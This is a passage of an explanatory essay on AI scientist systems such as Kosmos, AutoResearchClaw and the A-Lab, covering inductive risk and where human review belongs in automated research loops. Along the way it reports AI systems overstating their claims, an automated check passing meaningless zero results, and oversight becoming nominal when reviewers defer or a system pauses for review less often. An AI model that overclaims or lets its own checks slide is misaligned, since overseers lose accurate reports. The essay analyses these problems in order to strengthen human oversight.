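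The study covers only two papers. The graders knew they were reading an AI's work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. A second run on the tables question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in similar ways, although that agent did find realistic data. The team plans to repeat the experiment with newer models.

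Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, separate interpretation from the work that leads up to it. Kosmos, an AI scientist made by Edison Scientific, is given a dataset and an objective by a person, then spends up to 12 hours analysing the data, reading papers and proposing hypotheses. Its developers asked expert scientists to check 102 statements from three of its reports. The experts had to do their own analysis or search the literature, without seeing Kosmos's code or the papers it had cited.

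| Kind of statement | Share the experts supported |
|---|---|
| Based on data analysis | 85.5% |
| Based on the literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 57.9% |
| All | 79.4% |

The percentages are consistent with 55 statements about data, 28 about the literature and 19 interpretations. The experts would then have supported 11 of the 19 interpretations, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be between about 36% and 77%. The drop is still large enough to take seriously, and the evaluators also said Kosmos tends to overstate its claims.

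One of its studies shows how that happens. Kosmos analysed chemicals in the brains of mice whose bodies had cooled, and its figures for the 15 leading chemicals almost exactly matched those of the scientists who had collected the data. Like them, it concluded that the cooled brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA. But it also ruled out that the brains were making new ones from scratch. The data recorded only how much of each chemical was present, not how fast the brains were making it or using it up. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that the data therefore couldn't settle the point.

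These results show that interpretation was the weakest part of a 2025 system, but not that people are better at it, because nobody put a similar set of interpretations by human scientists through the same check. If one expert had used her own analysis to judge the football teams' conclusions as "supported" or "refuted", many of those conclusions would have failed too.

### What outsiders can check

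Most developers of AI scientists don't publish enough for anyone to make these comparisons. Ding and colleagues audited 24 systems and found that public code was common but few developers had released the records needed to reproduce a run. Developers of only 38% of the systems reported any method for checking that an idea was new, and developers of a third didn't disclose how they had chosen which results to report. Without that disclosure, a program that writes 50 papers, of which only the best is shown, may look as good as a program that writes one good paper.

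In this audit, a loop counted as externally validated only if a physical measurement or an independent checker decided whether the hypothesis should change. Of the nine closed loops, only CAMEO, a materials system from 2020, qualified, because physical measurements determined its next experiment. Seven of the others used feedback such as a benchmark score or an automated reviewer's verdict, and the published material on the remaining one didn't show how its feedback worked. ChatBattery, a more recent system, had its proposed material tested in a laboratory, but only at the end. None of the 22 systems from the era of language models had such a check inside the loop.

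The audit shows that developers have mostly let their systems evaluate their own work. This is a different problem from a lack of human judges, because the check that CAMEO passed was a measurement, which a program can order.

The audit itself required people to judge research, and they found it hard. One person classified all the systems, and a second independently classified ten. The two agreed 90% of the time about what the developers had released but only half the time about how autonomous a system was, so the figures for published code are much firmer than the count of nine closed loops. The second person worked from abstracts alone, which probably explains some of the disagreement. Ding and colleagues didn't test whether the published code still runs. They also concentrated on research done by computer, with only five systems from fields such as chemistry and materials, so their figures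 shouldn't be applied to robotic laboratories in general.

### Does adding a person help?

Combining human and AI judgement has had mixed results. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the person was the better judge, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was.

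Newer work on research tasks doesn't show a clear benefit either. In Chen and colleagues' study, reviewers gave almost the same overall scores to teams that worked with AI and teams of people only. Revision helped both kinds of team and raised the average score by 0.18 points. No program worked alone, so the study is more informative about replacing a human partner with a program than about adding a person to a program.

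*Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (Bassen, Bunstine and colleagues, 2026) compared chemists with a language model at writing recipes for ceramic compounds. Each recipe is a prediction that a synthesis will work, and the laboratory tested each one twice. For known compounds, attempts succeeded 83% of the time with human recipes and 75% with the model's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For previously unreported compounds, 17% of attempts with human recipes and 22% with the model's produced evidence of something new. When both recipes for a target failed, the chemists and the model were given the results and tried again.

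The second round helps show whether the chemists or the model learn more from a failure. Both had failed to make one lanthanum nickel oxide because their temperatures and oxygen pressures were too low, and both succeeded after seeing the results. Neither managed to make a compound of samarium and cobalt in either round. Across all the known compounds, the chemists' success rate after the second round was 79% and the model's was 71%, so the chemists kept about the same small lead. The chemists also did somewhat better with unreported compounds, at 22% against the model's 14%, but the numbers are small. The model improved its recipes after a failure about as well as the chemists did, though Bassen and colleagues didn't test whether a jointly written recipe would have beaten both.

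The best find came by accident, when an ingredient reacted with the platinum crucible that a chemist's recipe called for and formed a compound with a new type of structure. The chemists could identify the compound because they were growing crystals to explain some unidentified peaks. A program that recorded only whether the target had formed would have counted the run as a failure.

Average success rates don't show whether two judges make the same mistakes, which matters when a laboratory combines their judgements. Suppose each result is either true or false, and a program judges 90% of them correctly and a person 80%. The table shows what happens to 100 results in two cases, one where the program's and the person's mistakes are unrelated, and one where the person makes all of the program's mistakes plus ten more.

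| | Unrelated mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 80 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 10 |
| They disagree | 26 | 10 |
| Accuracy when they agree | 97% | 89% |

A person who judges results less accurately than the program is still very useful if her mistakes are unrelated to the program's. She disagrees with the program on eight of its ten mistakes, and a result on which they agree is more trustworthy than either judgement alone. If she shares the program's mistakes, she is as accurate as before, but her agreement adds no evidence that the program is right. A second copy of the program would be more accurate than her on average, but it wouldn't catch the program's mistakes either.

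The benefit also depends on what the laboratory does with the 26 disagreements. If it always sides with the person, its accuracy will be 80%, the same as hers and lower than the machine's alone. This is one way a combination can do worse than the better of its two members, as in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. If the laboratory instead settles each disagreement with a further test that is right 95% of the time, it will judge about 97 of the 100 results correctly with only 26 tests.

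The lenient automated reviewer could be useful in the same way. At the 2025 rates, it was 1.6 times as likely to accept a paper the conference had accepted as one the conference had rejected. For human reviewers, the figure was 2.8. If both figures held for the same papers and the mistakes were unrelated, a paper the conference had accepted would be about 4.5 times as likely as a rejected one to be accepted by both. Acceptance by both would be better evidence than either verdict alone, though only of what a conference would decide.

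Nobody has measured how much the mistakes of people and programs overlap across research, and the evidence is mixed. GPT-4.1 seemed to favour AI-assisted proposals when people didn't, which suggests that they make different mistakes. The automated and human reviewers of the agents' papers found many of the same faults, but agreeing on real faults doesn't show that they make the same mistakes. Bisht and colleagues found that models from different providers proposed rather similar hypotheses, so a second model may be less independent than it looks. People can share blind spots too, as the A-Lab's researchers and the journal's reviewers did about disordered crystals. Reading a program's verdict first may also make a person's judgement less independent. The experts who checked Kosmos avoided this by doing their own analysis.

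Another test can't settle some disagreements, however independent the judges are, until the analysts agree on what they want to know. If one analyst adjusts for a footballer's position and another doesn't, data from more matches would make both estimates more precise, but the estimates would still differ.

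## Decisions that evidence alone does not make

Evidence can show how likely a compound is to be safe, but somebody still has to decide whether that is likely enough. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that such decisions make ethics part of science. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, and no evidence makes a hypothesis certain. To accept one, a scientist must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be.

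Rudner compares the hypothesis that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Most people would want to be much surer about the drug. He also asks how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists needed to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they didn't insist on being surer. Philosophers call the risk of harm from accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk".

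### How sure is sure enough?

Suppose a research loop screens ingredients for a skin cream and must approve or discard each compound. Wrongly approving a toxic compound does 99 units of harm, and wrongly discarding a safe one does 1. If the probability that a compound is safe is p, approving it has an expected cost of 99 × (1 − p) and discarding it has an expected cost of p. Approval is the cheaper choice only when p is above 0.99. If the two mistakes were equally costly, it would be the cheaper choice whenever p was above 0.5. In general, the loop should approve a compound when

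p > cost of wrong approval / (cost of wrong approval + cost of wrong discard)

Suppose a compound has a 0.95 probability of being safe. If approving an unsafe compound counts as a loss of 99 and discarding a safe one as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 4.95 for approving it and 0.95 for discarding it, so the loop should discard it. If the two losses are equal, the loop should approve it. Two laboratories could therefore agree about every measurement and still make opposite decisions because they weigh the two mistakes differently.

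The costs also determine how much testing is worthwhile. At costs of 99 and 1, a test that showed for certain whether this compound was safe would save 0.95 units on average. At equal costs of 1, the same test would save only 0.05. Another measurement is often the best response to ambiguous feedback, but a program can't use the evidence alone to decide when to stop measuring.

### Reporting a probability instead

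In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) replies that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. His example is the hypothesis that a batch of vaccine contains no active polio virus. A doctor wants to vaccinate a child and a vet wants to vaccinate a pet monkey. The same probability might be high enough for the monkey but not for the child, so a scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis for both the doctor and the vet will serve one of them badly. Always using the strictest threshold doesn't help, because it would be too strict for the vet. Jeffrey concludes that the scientist should report the probability and let the doctor and the vet make their own decisions.

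Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.95 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.95, and so has already decided that the evidence for that figure is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted Rudner's argument among the most serious objections to his view. He also admitted that his account doesn't look much like ordinary science, since physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations without giving their probability.

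Jeffrey's advice is easier to follow in a program than in a textbook. Adam kept a probability for each hypothesis and revised it after each experiment, and never had to declare it final. But a laboratory eventually has to report a result. Suppose its analysis puts the probability that a skin-cream ingredient is safe somewhere between 0.98 and 0.995, and a regulator wants one number. The compound passes or fails depending on whether the laboratory reports the lower or the higher figure. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results.

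### Choices made before there is a probability

Douglas (2000) argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that scientists face inductive risk long before they accept or reject a hypothesis. Her examples come from experiments testing whether dioxins, a group of pollutants, cause cancer in rats.

When researchers plan an experiment to test the effects of dioxins on rats, they choose a level of statistical significance. A stricter level produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. False alarms lead to unnecessary costs for industry, while missed effects lead to rules that don't protect the public well enough. Using more rats would reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study of just 200 rats cost about $3 million.

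Researchers then have to decide how to classify what they see. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of liver tumours in female rats that became central to the regulation of dioxins. Pathologists evaluated the same slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours. The last evaluation, requested by the paper industry, led Maine to relax its rules, although the seven pathologists involved couldn't agree and settled cases by majority vote. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will tend to make dioxins look safer than they are, and one who calls them all cancerous will do the opposite. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would have reduced this problem, but the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers, so the pathologists could have guessed which rats received them.

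It is also uncertain whether a low enough dose of dioxin is safe. Rats on the lowest dose didn't get significantly more tumours than rats given none, but each group had only 50 rats. If the lowest dose gave cancer to an extra 1% of rats, there would be a 61% chance that it caused no extra tumours among those 50.

Douglas's examples make Jeffrey's division of labour harder to maintain. A scientist's choices about borderline slides affect her reported probability that dioxins are dangerous, and the regulator may not know she made them.

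Software can expose some of these choices. Instead of calling each growth harmless or malignant, a program that reads slides could estimate the probability that it is cancerous and use that estimate in the rest of the analysis. It could also repeat the analysis with the borderline growths counted each way. If dioxins look equally dangerous either way, nobody has to choose how to count them. If the answer changes, the program can report that, and the regulator can decide which mistake would be worse. Somebody must still decide which alternatives the program should try, and no list will include them all. But reporting how the choices affect the result comes closer to what Rudner wanted, since he thought objectivity required scientists to acknowledge their value judgments and be precise about them.

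### When several theories fit the data

Sometimes the data don't support even a rough probability. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, describes how people can still make decisions using what economists call partial identification. They work out the range of answers that the data and some believable assumptions allow, instead of adding doubtful assumptions until only one answer is left.

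Suppose researchers running a drug trial lose touch with a fifth of the patients, and 90% of the rest recover. If none of the missing patients recovered, the recovery rate for the whole trial is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. If they all did, it is 92%. A larger trial that lost the same share of patients would leave the same gap. The researchers could get a single figure of 90% by assuming that the missing patients did as well as the others, but some may have left because they were getting worse. Stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility".

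A similar approach works when several theories fit the data. Suppose a manufacturer must choose between two battery coatings, and two theories of how batteries age fit all the laboratory's measurements. The manufacturer's "regret" is the battery life it loses by not picking the better coating.

| | Life if theory 1 is right | Life if theory 2 is right | Shortest life | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
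| Coating A | 7 years | 6 years | 6 years | 3 years |
| Coating B | 5 years | 9 years | 5 years | 2 years |

A manufacturer that wants the best worst case ("maximin") should choose A, while one that wants to keep its largest regret small ("minimax regret") should choose B. It could reduce the largest regret further, to an average of 1.2 years per battery, by using B on 60% of its batteries and A on the rest. If the manufacturer can put a probability on theory 2 and wants the longest average life, it should choose B when that probability is above 0.4.

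None of these rules requires anybody to accept either theory, so Manski has an answer to Rudner's claim that scientists must accept and reject hypotheses. But the manufacturer still makes a value judgment when it chooses a rule. Jeffrey thought planning for the worst case was usually too pessimistic, because it treats nature as an opponent who wants the experimenter to lose. Such planning might be sensible for an aircraft battery but silly for a torch battery. Manski says that when no option is best under every theory, a decision can be reasonable, but nobody can show that it is optimal.

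He proposes that society should decide what counts as a good outcome and researchers should list the possible states of the world. This division is clear, but the method assumes that the list is complete. If the batteries fail for a third reason that isn't on the list, any of the three rules may lead to the wrong coating. The two laboratories that blamed their furnace or their compound had the same problem, because they had not considered the evaporating ingredient.

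Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, doubt that the current approach to machine learning will produce systems that handle missing data better than people do. But they say that human researchers have never agreed on which assumptions to make about missing data, so this doubt isn't a reason to think that people handle it better than machines. In their account, a decision maker can be a person or a machine, and decision theory doesn't determine what either should value.

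### What a person has to decide

Once people have set the costs at 99 and 1, a program can calculate the threshold, estimate how likely each of a million compounds is to be safe, and approve or discard each one. It can also fill in the battery table and apply whichever rule the manufacturer prefers. Rudner's argument is a reason for people to control the costs, even if machines become better at estimating every probability. It doesn't show that a person has to judge each compound, since applying the same threshold by hand would only add human error.

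The argument also doesn't give special authority to the scientists who run the loop. The company that makes the skin cream might think that discarding a profitable ingredient is nearly as bad as approving a toxic one, and its customers might disagree. The chemist knows more about the compounds than the customers do, but that doesn't entitle her to decide how much risk they should take. A regulator or a patients' group could have the authority to decide how bad each mistake is, even if it never sees any results.

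The best reply is that unforeseen results can change how much harm a mistake would do, just as they can change the aims of an investigation. Suppose the loop finds an ingredient that kills malaria parasites and has a 0.95 probability of being safe. The threshold of 0.99 made sense when discarding a safe compound meant losing one of many possible skin creams. If wrongly discarding this one would do 33 units of harm, the threshold falls to 99/132, or 0.75, and the loop should keep it, but a program that has only the old threshold will discard it.

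A rule that sends unusual cases to a person would help, but it is hard to write. Le Cong of Stanford University, who co-founded LabOS, told the biotechnology magazine GEN that he recommends instructing AI systems that "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval." That is a sensible precaution against a program editing a gene nobody asked it to edit. It wouldn't save the malaria drug, because discarding compounds is part of the protocol. The laboratory would also need a rule about surprising results, such as referring to a person any compound that is active against a serious disease. People can foresee some surprises, and a language model might recognise others, but it could miss important ones or refer so many that nobody reads them.

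The possibility of surprises is a good reason to keep people available and to have the loop report to them what it is discarding and why, but not to have them approve every result. Cong also wants people to interpret the results, because he thinks AI systems that interpret everything will start to make things up. A more accurate system would reduce that worry, but it wouldn't settle how much a malaria drug is worth.

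### Who answers for the result

People may also be needed because somebody has to answer for a result that turns out to be wrong. *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), recommends four conditions for authorship. An author must have made a substantial contribution to the work, helped to write or critically review the paper, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for all of it. Under this guidance, journals shouldn't list chatbots as authors, because a chatbot can't be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. The people who submit the paper are responsible for whatever AI contributed. ICMJE (2026) expanded its guidance on AI in January.

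The ban would still apply to a chatbot that never made mistakes, since the stated reason is responsibility. But the rules don't require a person to have interpreted the data. Designing the study can count as a substantial contribution, so a scientist could leave the analysis to software, describe its use in the methods section, and qualify as an author if she met the other three conditions. If a loop also chose the question and designed the study, a person who merely supervised it might be responsible for the paper without qualifying as its author, because ICMJE says that general supervision of a research group isn't enough for authorship.

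It is less clear whether a person can answer for work that she can't check. Scientists already do this to some extent. A doctor who runs a clinical trial may be unable to follow the statistician's code. ICMJE expects her to know who is responsible for each part of the work, to have confidence in her co-authors' integrity, and to make sure that somebody properly investigates any questions about the work. It doesn't expect her to redo the statistician's part. If a reader finds an error, the doctor can go to the statistician, who understands the code and has his own reputation to protect.

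If an AI scientist wrote the code, she can ask it for an explanation, but it has no reputation to lose if the explanation is wrong, so she needs another way to investigate. If the laboratory has kept the code, the raw data and a record of what the system did, she can ask an independent expert to repeat the analysis. The A-Lab's researchers could respond to their critics by refitting the diffraction patterns by hand because they still had the patterns. With such records, a person can answer for the work without having checked every step in advance.

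Without those records, she can still accept the blame, just as a company can pay for the harm its product does even if nobody there understands what went wrong. Payment may compensate the victims, and it gives the company a reason to choose its software carefully. But her signature doesn't make the result more reliable, and it may mislead readers who assume she understood the work. People who are responsible for results should therefore have records, time and the power to withdraw a result. This would accomplish much more than requiring somebody to sign each result without being able to investigate it.

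### Choosing the questions

Rudner didn't base his argument on scientists' choice of which problems to study, because his opponents could say that this choice comes before science begins. That objection doesn't matter much for an automated loop, because somebody or something still has to make the choice.

Choosing a question, like approving a compound, involves both facts and values. The question of what limits today's solid-state batteries is factual, and a program with good data might answer it better than a chemist. Whether easier recycling is worth a loss of conductivity depends on what people want. Bisht and colleagues say that current systems inherit such choices from people. They think a truly autonomous AI scientist would have to choose its own problems. That may be right as a definition of autonomy, but it isn't obvious that people should want an AI scientist to have it.

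People don't always use this authority well. Bisht and colleagues describe much of today's AI-driven research as "technology-push", meaning that researchers start with a powerful tool and look for problems that suit it. Scientists have an incentive to work this way. Bisht and colleagues cite a study that linked AI to a narrower range of topics and a 22% fall in engagement between scientists, yet scientists who used AI received 4.84 times as many citations as others. A program that looked for neglected questions might do better.

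A program could propose research questions without taking control of the aims, because people can decide that a question is worth answering without having thought of it themselves. The Chalmers system picks its own questions about yeast, within a field that people chose. A funding agency already chooses among proposals that other people wrote, and could do the same with proposals from a program. The agency would still need to know what each project might achieve, what it would cost and who might be harmed, and it would need to be free to reject every proposal.

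## Where human oversight should sit in the loop

A funding agency that chooses among a program's proposals acts before any experiment begins. People can also step in later, and they can prevent different mistakes at each stage.

People can oversee an AI-driven search for a catalyst at several points in the loop. They can set the aim, including how active and long-lived a material must be to count as a success. They can approve each experiment, which is their last chance to stop a dangerous mixture or save a scarce ingredient. They can step in when the software flags a decision for them, though this works only if it reliably detects when it needs help. They can check how the software interprets each measurement before it picks the next experiment, so that one mistake doesn't misdirect the experiments that follow. They can audit a sample of results afterwards. Or they can confirm a claim before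 anybody outside the laboratory relies on it, but by then the laboratory has already paid for the experiments.

Many AI scientist systems make only one of these places easy to use. Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sorted 19 systems by the main way they take human feedback. Seven take it on the finished output, four after a phase such as the literature review, and four on the research plan. The other four let a person interrupt or redirect work in progress.

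Some settings rule out human oversight at certain points in the loop. Xu and colleagues describe PIXL, an instrument on the Perseverance rover that recognises interesting spots on Martian rock and measures them for longer. Scientists on Earth can't approve each measurement because of the communication delay, so they supply the decision rules beforehand and interpret the readings afterwards.

### Levels of autonomy

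King describes the division of work between people and machines with a single scale.

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only the calculations or searches that people request | Everything else |
| 1 | One limited task, such as analysing data | Define the task and interpret the result |
| 2 | Several linked tasks, perhaps including proposing experiments | Select, approve and pass information between steps |
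| 3 | Chooses and runs experiments and updates a model, within a set question | Set the objective, the possible actions and the limits |
| 4 | Runs a research programme in a broad field and forms its own smaller questions | Set the main goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
| 5 | Finds important problems and invents concepts and methods | Take no part in the process of discovery |

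The A-Lab roughly fits level 3. Robin, the system that suggested an eye-disease drug, is harder to place. Its agents chose the approach and the drugs to test, which sounds like level 4, but people ran every experiment, which sounds like level 2. A level 5 system could still produce trivial or incorrect work, so King wants developers to report reliability and risk separately from the level.

Xu and colleagues record which of their six decisions a laboratory has handed over, rather than rating it on a single scale. In effect, they ask who sets the objective, who picks the next experiment, who carries it out and who decides whether the evidence supports the claim. This is more useful for deciding where to put oversight, because a reader can't learn from "Level 3" that people at the A-Lab took over when the automatic fit was poor, or that nobody used a second kind of measurement to confirm the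 compounds.

### Experiments on where people intervene

The AutoResearchClaw system takes a research idea through 23 stages, from a literature search to a finished paper. In *AutoResearchClaw*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran it on ten machine-learning topics in seven modes, which differed in when it received expert guidance. They scored the papers from 1 to 10 and counted scores of at least 5 as acceptable. The last column gives the numbers implied by their percentages.

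| Mode | When guidance arrived | Valid papers | Average score | Acceptable papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | Never | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Pre-Experiment | Literature screening, hypotheses, experiment design | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | Analysis of results, draft, final check | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
| Gate-Only | Literature screening, experiment design, final check | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| CoPilot | All six of the stages above | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
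| Thorough | Eight stages, at the boundaries between phases | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Step-by-Step | All 23 stages | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

Early and late guidance helped with different problems. On one topic, early guidance cut an experiment from 240 combinations of conditions, too many for the time available, to 60. Late guidance kept the paper's claims in line with its data, but it couldn't supply experiments the system had failed to run. Each kind alone produced three acceptable papers, compared with two without guidance and seven with CoPilot, which combined them. Liu and colleagues conclude that guidance at a few important points works better than either full autonomy or approval of every stage.

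The experiment is too small to establish that. With only ten topics, the difference between CoPilot's seven acceptable papers and Gate-Only's five could easily be luck. The paper also gives two counts of CoPilot's interventions, 6 and 19, so it is hard to tell how much guidance the improvement took. In the one example Liu and colleagues describe in detail, the scores came from the system's own final check, which is one of the stages CoPilot guided.

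No live experts took part either, because scripts supplied the guidance. Step-by-Step mode received the same guidance as CoPilot at the six important stages and mostly simple approvals at the others, yet its average score was two points lower. With scripted guidance, reviewer fatigue can't explain the difference. Liu and colleagues think the extra approvals added noise.

The detailed example compared ways to test a model on data it hasn't trained on. Without guidance, the system reported zero bias for all eight methods. Its check for invented numbers accepted the zeros because the experiment had produced them. Another automated check flagged the identical results, but the run continued. In CoPilot mode, the guidance included an instruction to make sure that the methods gave different results. A person might well have noticed the problem too, but a rule that stopped the run at that warning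 would have prevented the useless paper.

Letting the system decide when to ask for help would save people's time if it asked at the right moments. Emami and colleagues tested this on ten research tasks, using an agent built on GPT-5-mini, a small model. Without a way to ask questions, the agent scored 0.39. When they gave it a tool for asking the user and encouraged it to seek feedback, it asked one question across the ten tasks and scored 0.36. When they told it to ask before every action, it asked 92 questions and its score fell to 0.24.

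Nobody answered these questions. The agent received only an automatic message to continue, so the fall from 0.39 to 0.24 reflects the harm from interruptions without the benefit of answers. The single question is more informative, because the agent tended to make an assumption and carry on when it lacked something it needed. A laboratory that relies on such an agent to report its doubts will hear about few of them, though a stronger model might do better.

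Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, tried to supply human judgement without a person present. They stored one researcher's preferences about research in a program called kkanbu, and let their loop consult it at four points in each cycle, such as when choosing the next experiment. The loop had to train a simulated four-legged robot to cross a room full of obstacles. They ran the loop with kkanbu for 45 experiments and without it for 34.

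The stored preferences didn't clearly improve the scores. The best controller from training alone came from the run without kkanbu and scored 91.0 out of 100. The run with kkanbu reached 92.4 by adding a filter to an already trained controller, but the filter's setting was chosen on the same tests that produced the score. kkanbu did change the kinds of experiments the loop ran. Five of the experiments with kkanbu adjusted the robot's behaviour after training, and none of the 34 without it did. Without kkanbu, the loop found the same fault in the training examples in seven separate lines of research before acting on it in one of them.

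In both runs, the loop rejected about three-quarters of its own hypotheses. Zhang and colleagues credit the loop's rules for this. Before each experiment, the loop had to record a prediction and what would refute it, and it couldn't edit the record afterwards. One experiment improved the score by 2.6 points but counted as a failure because the prediction required a gain of 3.

The study covers one simulated task and one person's preferences. A different researcher operated each run, which may explain some of the differences. The instructions for both runs also contained many of the same preferences, which would have made kkanbu's effect look smaller. Still, the results fit the idea that people's judgement about aims affects what a loop investigates, and that fixed rules can largely keep its research honest.

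### A rule for placing people

These experiments can't show where a chemistry laboratory should put its people, so the laboratory has to decide based on its own circumstances. The most important factors are how ambiguous a result is, how good the independent check is, how serious or irreversible an error would be, and how many results a person can review.

If a result is ambiguous and an affordable measurement would separate the explanations, the loop should make that measurement before anyone spends time on the result. If the remaining question is about what people want, or depends on knowledge the program lacks, the result should go to a person. If an error could cause irreversible harm, a person should decide before the loop acts. Otherwise, human review can usually wait.

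She will rarely have time to review everything else, so the laboratory needs to know which reviews are worth the most. Roughly,

value of a review = p × m × s × L

where p is the chance that the result is wrong, m is the share of wrong results that the independent check misses, s is the share of the remaining errors that the reviewer catches, and L is the loss if a wrong result gets through. Ambiguity that the loop can't remove makes p larger.

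Suppose p is 0.2, m is 0.1 and s is 0.5. If a wrong result would cost £10,000, a review is worth £100, which easily justifies ten minutes of a chemist's time. If it would cost £100, the review is worth £1. The laboratory should start with the reviews that are worth the most per minute and continue until its reviewers run out of time. (The formula leaves out the cost of good results that the reviewer wrongly rejects.)

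People can easily underestimate the share of errors a checker misses when it resembles the system it is checking. Ding and colleagues mention ChemCrow, a chemistry agent built on GPT-4. Its developers found that GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell the agent's correct results from its flawed ones.

The rule puts people in different places in four kinds of research.

| | Ambiguity | Independent check | Cost of an error | Number to review | Main place for a person |
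|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Low | Excellent | Usually low | One statement per theorem | Checking what the statement means |
| Catalyst screen | Moderate | Good, if the laboratory repeats promising tests | Low per candidate | Thousands | Setting the target and auditing a sample |
| New phase | High | Weak with one kind of measurement | Moderate | Dozens | Reviewing the interpretation before release |
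| Drug candidate | High | Partial, since cells and animals differ from patients | Very high, sometimes irreversible | A few | Deciding whether to give it to people |

A mathematician checking a proof in Lean can read only the theorem and its definitions, because Lean's kernel checks the working, which can run to thousands of lines. If the proof is in ordinary language, a person has to check the working too. Emami and colleagues describe a complexity theorist who used Gemini 3 Pro to write up a result over eight prompts and had to correct a false assumption in one of the lemmas, which no kernel would have caught.

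In a catalyst screen, a false success will probably disappear when the laboratory repeats the test, so it does little harm. People can do more good by choosing the right target, because a loop that optimises a catalyst's activity when the real problem is its lifetime will waste the whole campaign.

A claimed new phase needs more attention. The loop should first trigger a different kind of measurement, and a crystallographer should then review the plots, the unexplained peaks and the other models that fit. If the review took an hour per claim, one person could have checked the A-Lab's 40 claimed successes in a working week, far less time than the two years of argument about them.

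An AI-driven loop could screen thousands of drug candidates without human approval, but people should decide whether to give one to the first volunteer, because it can do permanent harm and the volunteer has to consent to the risk. These decisions are also rare enough that doctors, regulators and ethics committees can review each one thoroughly.

### A thousand results a day

Suppose a loop produces 1,000 results a day and each takes 10 minutes to review carefully. Reviewing them all would take 167 person-hours, or 21 people working eight-hour days. A random 5% sample would take about eight hours, so one person could do it.

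Checking a random sample is a good way to estimate the error rate, but it catches few of the individual errors. If 20 of the 1,000 results are wrong, a sample of 50 will contain one of them on average, and about 35% of such samples will contain none. Over five such days, the chance of seeing none falls below 1%, so the laboratory would soon learn that it had a problem. But even a perfect reviewer would miss, on average, 19 of every 20 wrong results, because they wouldn't be in her sample.

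Errors often come in batches, which makes them easier to find by checking a few results. A badly miscalibrated balance may spoil every result that day, and a reviewer might discover this from the first five. Errors that affect only one unusual kind of sample are much harder to find this way.

Software can also select which results to send to a human reviewer. The check described earlier flagged a fifth of the A-Lab's claims. At the same rate, it would flag 200 results out of 1,000, which would take 33 hours to review. A laboratory with one reviewer might have her spend six hours on the 36 flagged results where an error would do the most harm, and two hours on 12 results chosen at random, which can reveal errors that the check misses.

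The human overseer should also see some of the results that the loop rejected or did not pursue, just as a laboratory should test some candidates that its simulator scored low. Xu and colleagues make a similar point about microscopes that select which areas to image. Their accuracy in those areas can't show what they missed elsewhere.

### When oversight is only nominal

A laboratory can have a person sign off on every result and still lack effective oversight. A reviewer who had to approve 1,000 results in an eight-hour day would have about 29 seconds for each.

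Giving a reviewer more time won't help if she sees only a summary. An AI scientist's report may read well but leave out the failed runs, or give a good overall score to a fit that leaves a peak unexplained. *Discovery Foundation Models* (Yang, Yin and Wu, 2026) recommends that a reviewer who has to approve an experiment should see exactly what the system plans to do, what it expects to happen, how uncertain it is, what the alternatives and risks are, and when it would stop. Reading all of this takes more work than reading a summary, which is another reason to ask for fewer approvals.

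Deference is harder to detect. If a program is right 98% of the time, a reviewer who approves everything without looking is also right 98% of the time, so her record looks excellent. A feature of AutoResearchClaw could make this worse. It pauses for a person when the system is uncertain, but less often at stages where past approvals show that the researcher nearly always agrees. This makes sense if she agrees after careful thought, but if she approves without reading, the system will pause less often even though she hasn't checked its work.

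People also miss errors that a program could easily catch. Emami and colleagues cite an analysis that found 100 invented citations in 51 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025. Software can check whether a cited paper exists, leaving reviewers more time to judge whether the paper supports the claim.

Reviewers may lose the skills their judgement depends on. Emami and colleagues cite a study by Shen and Tamkin in which relying on AI coding assistants reduced people's understanding of the concepts involved. The study was about programming, but a chemist who hasn't fitted a diffraction pattern by hand for five years might also get worse at recognising a bad fit. A laboratory could ask her to analyse a few raw patterns each week before she sees the program's answers. This would keep her in practice and make her judgement more independent.

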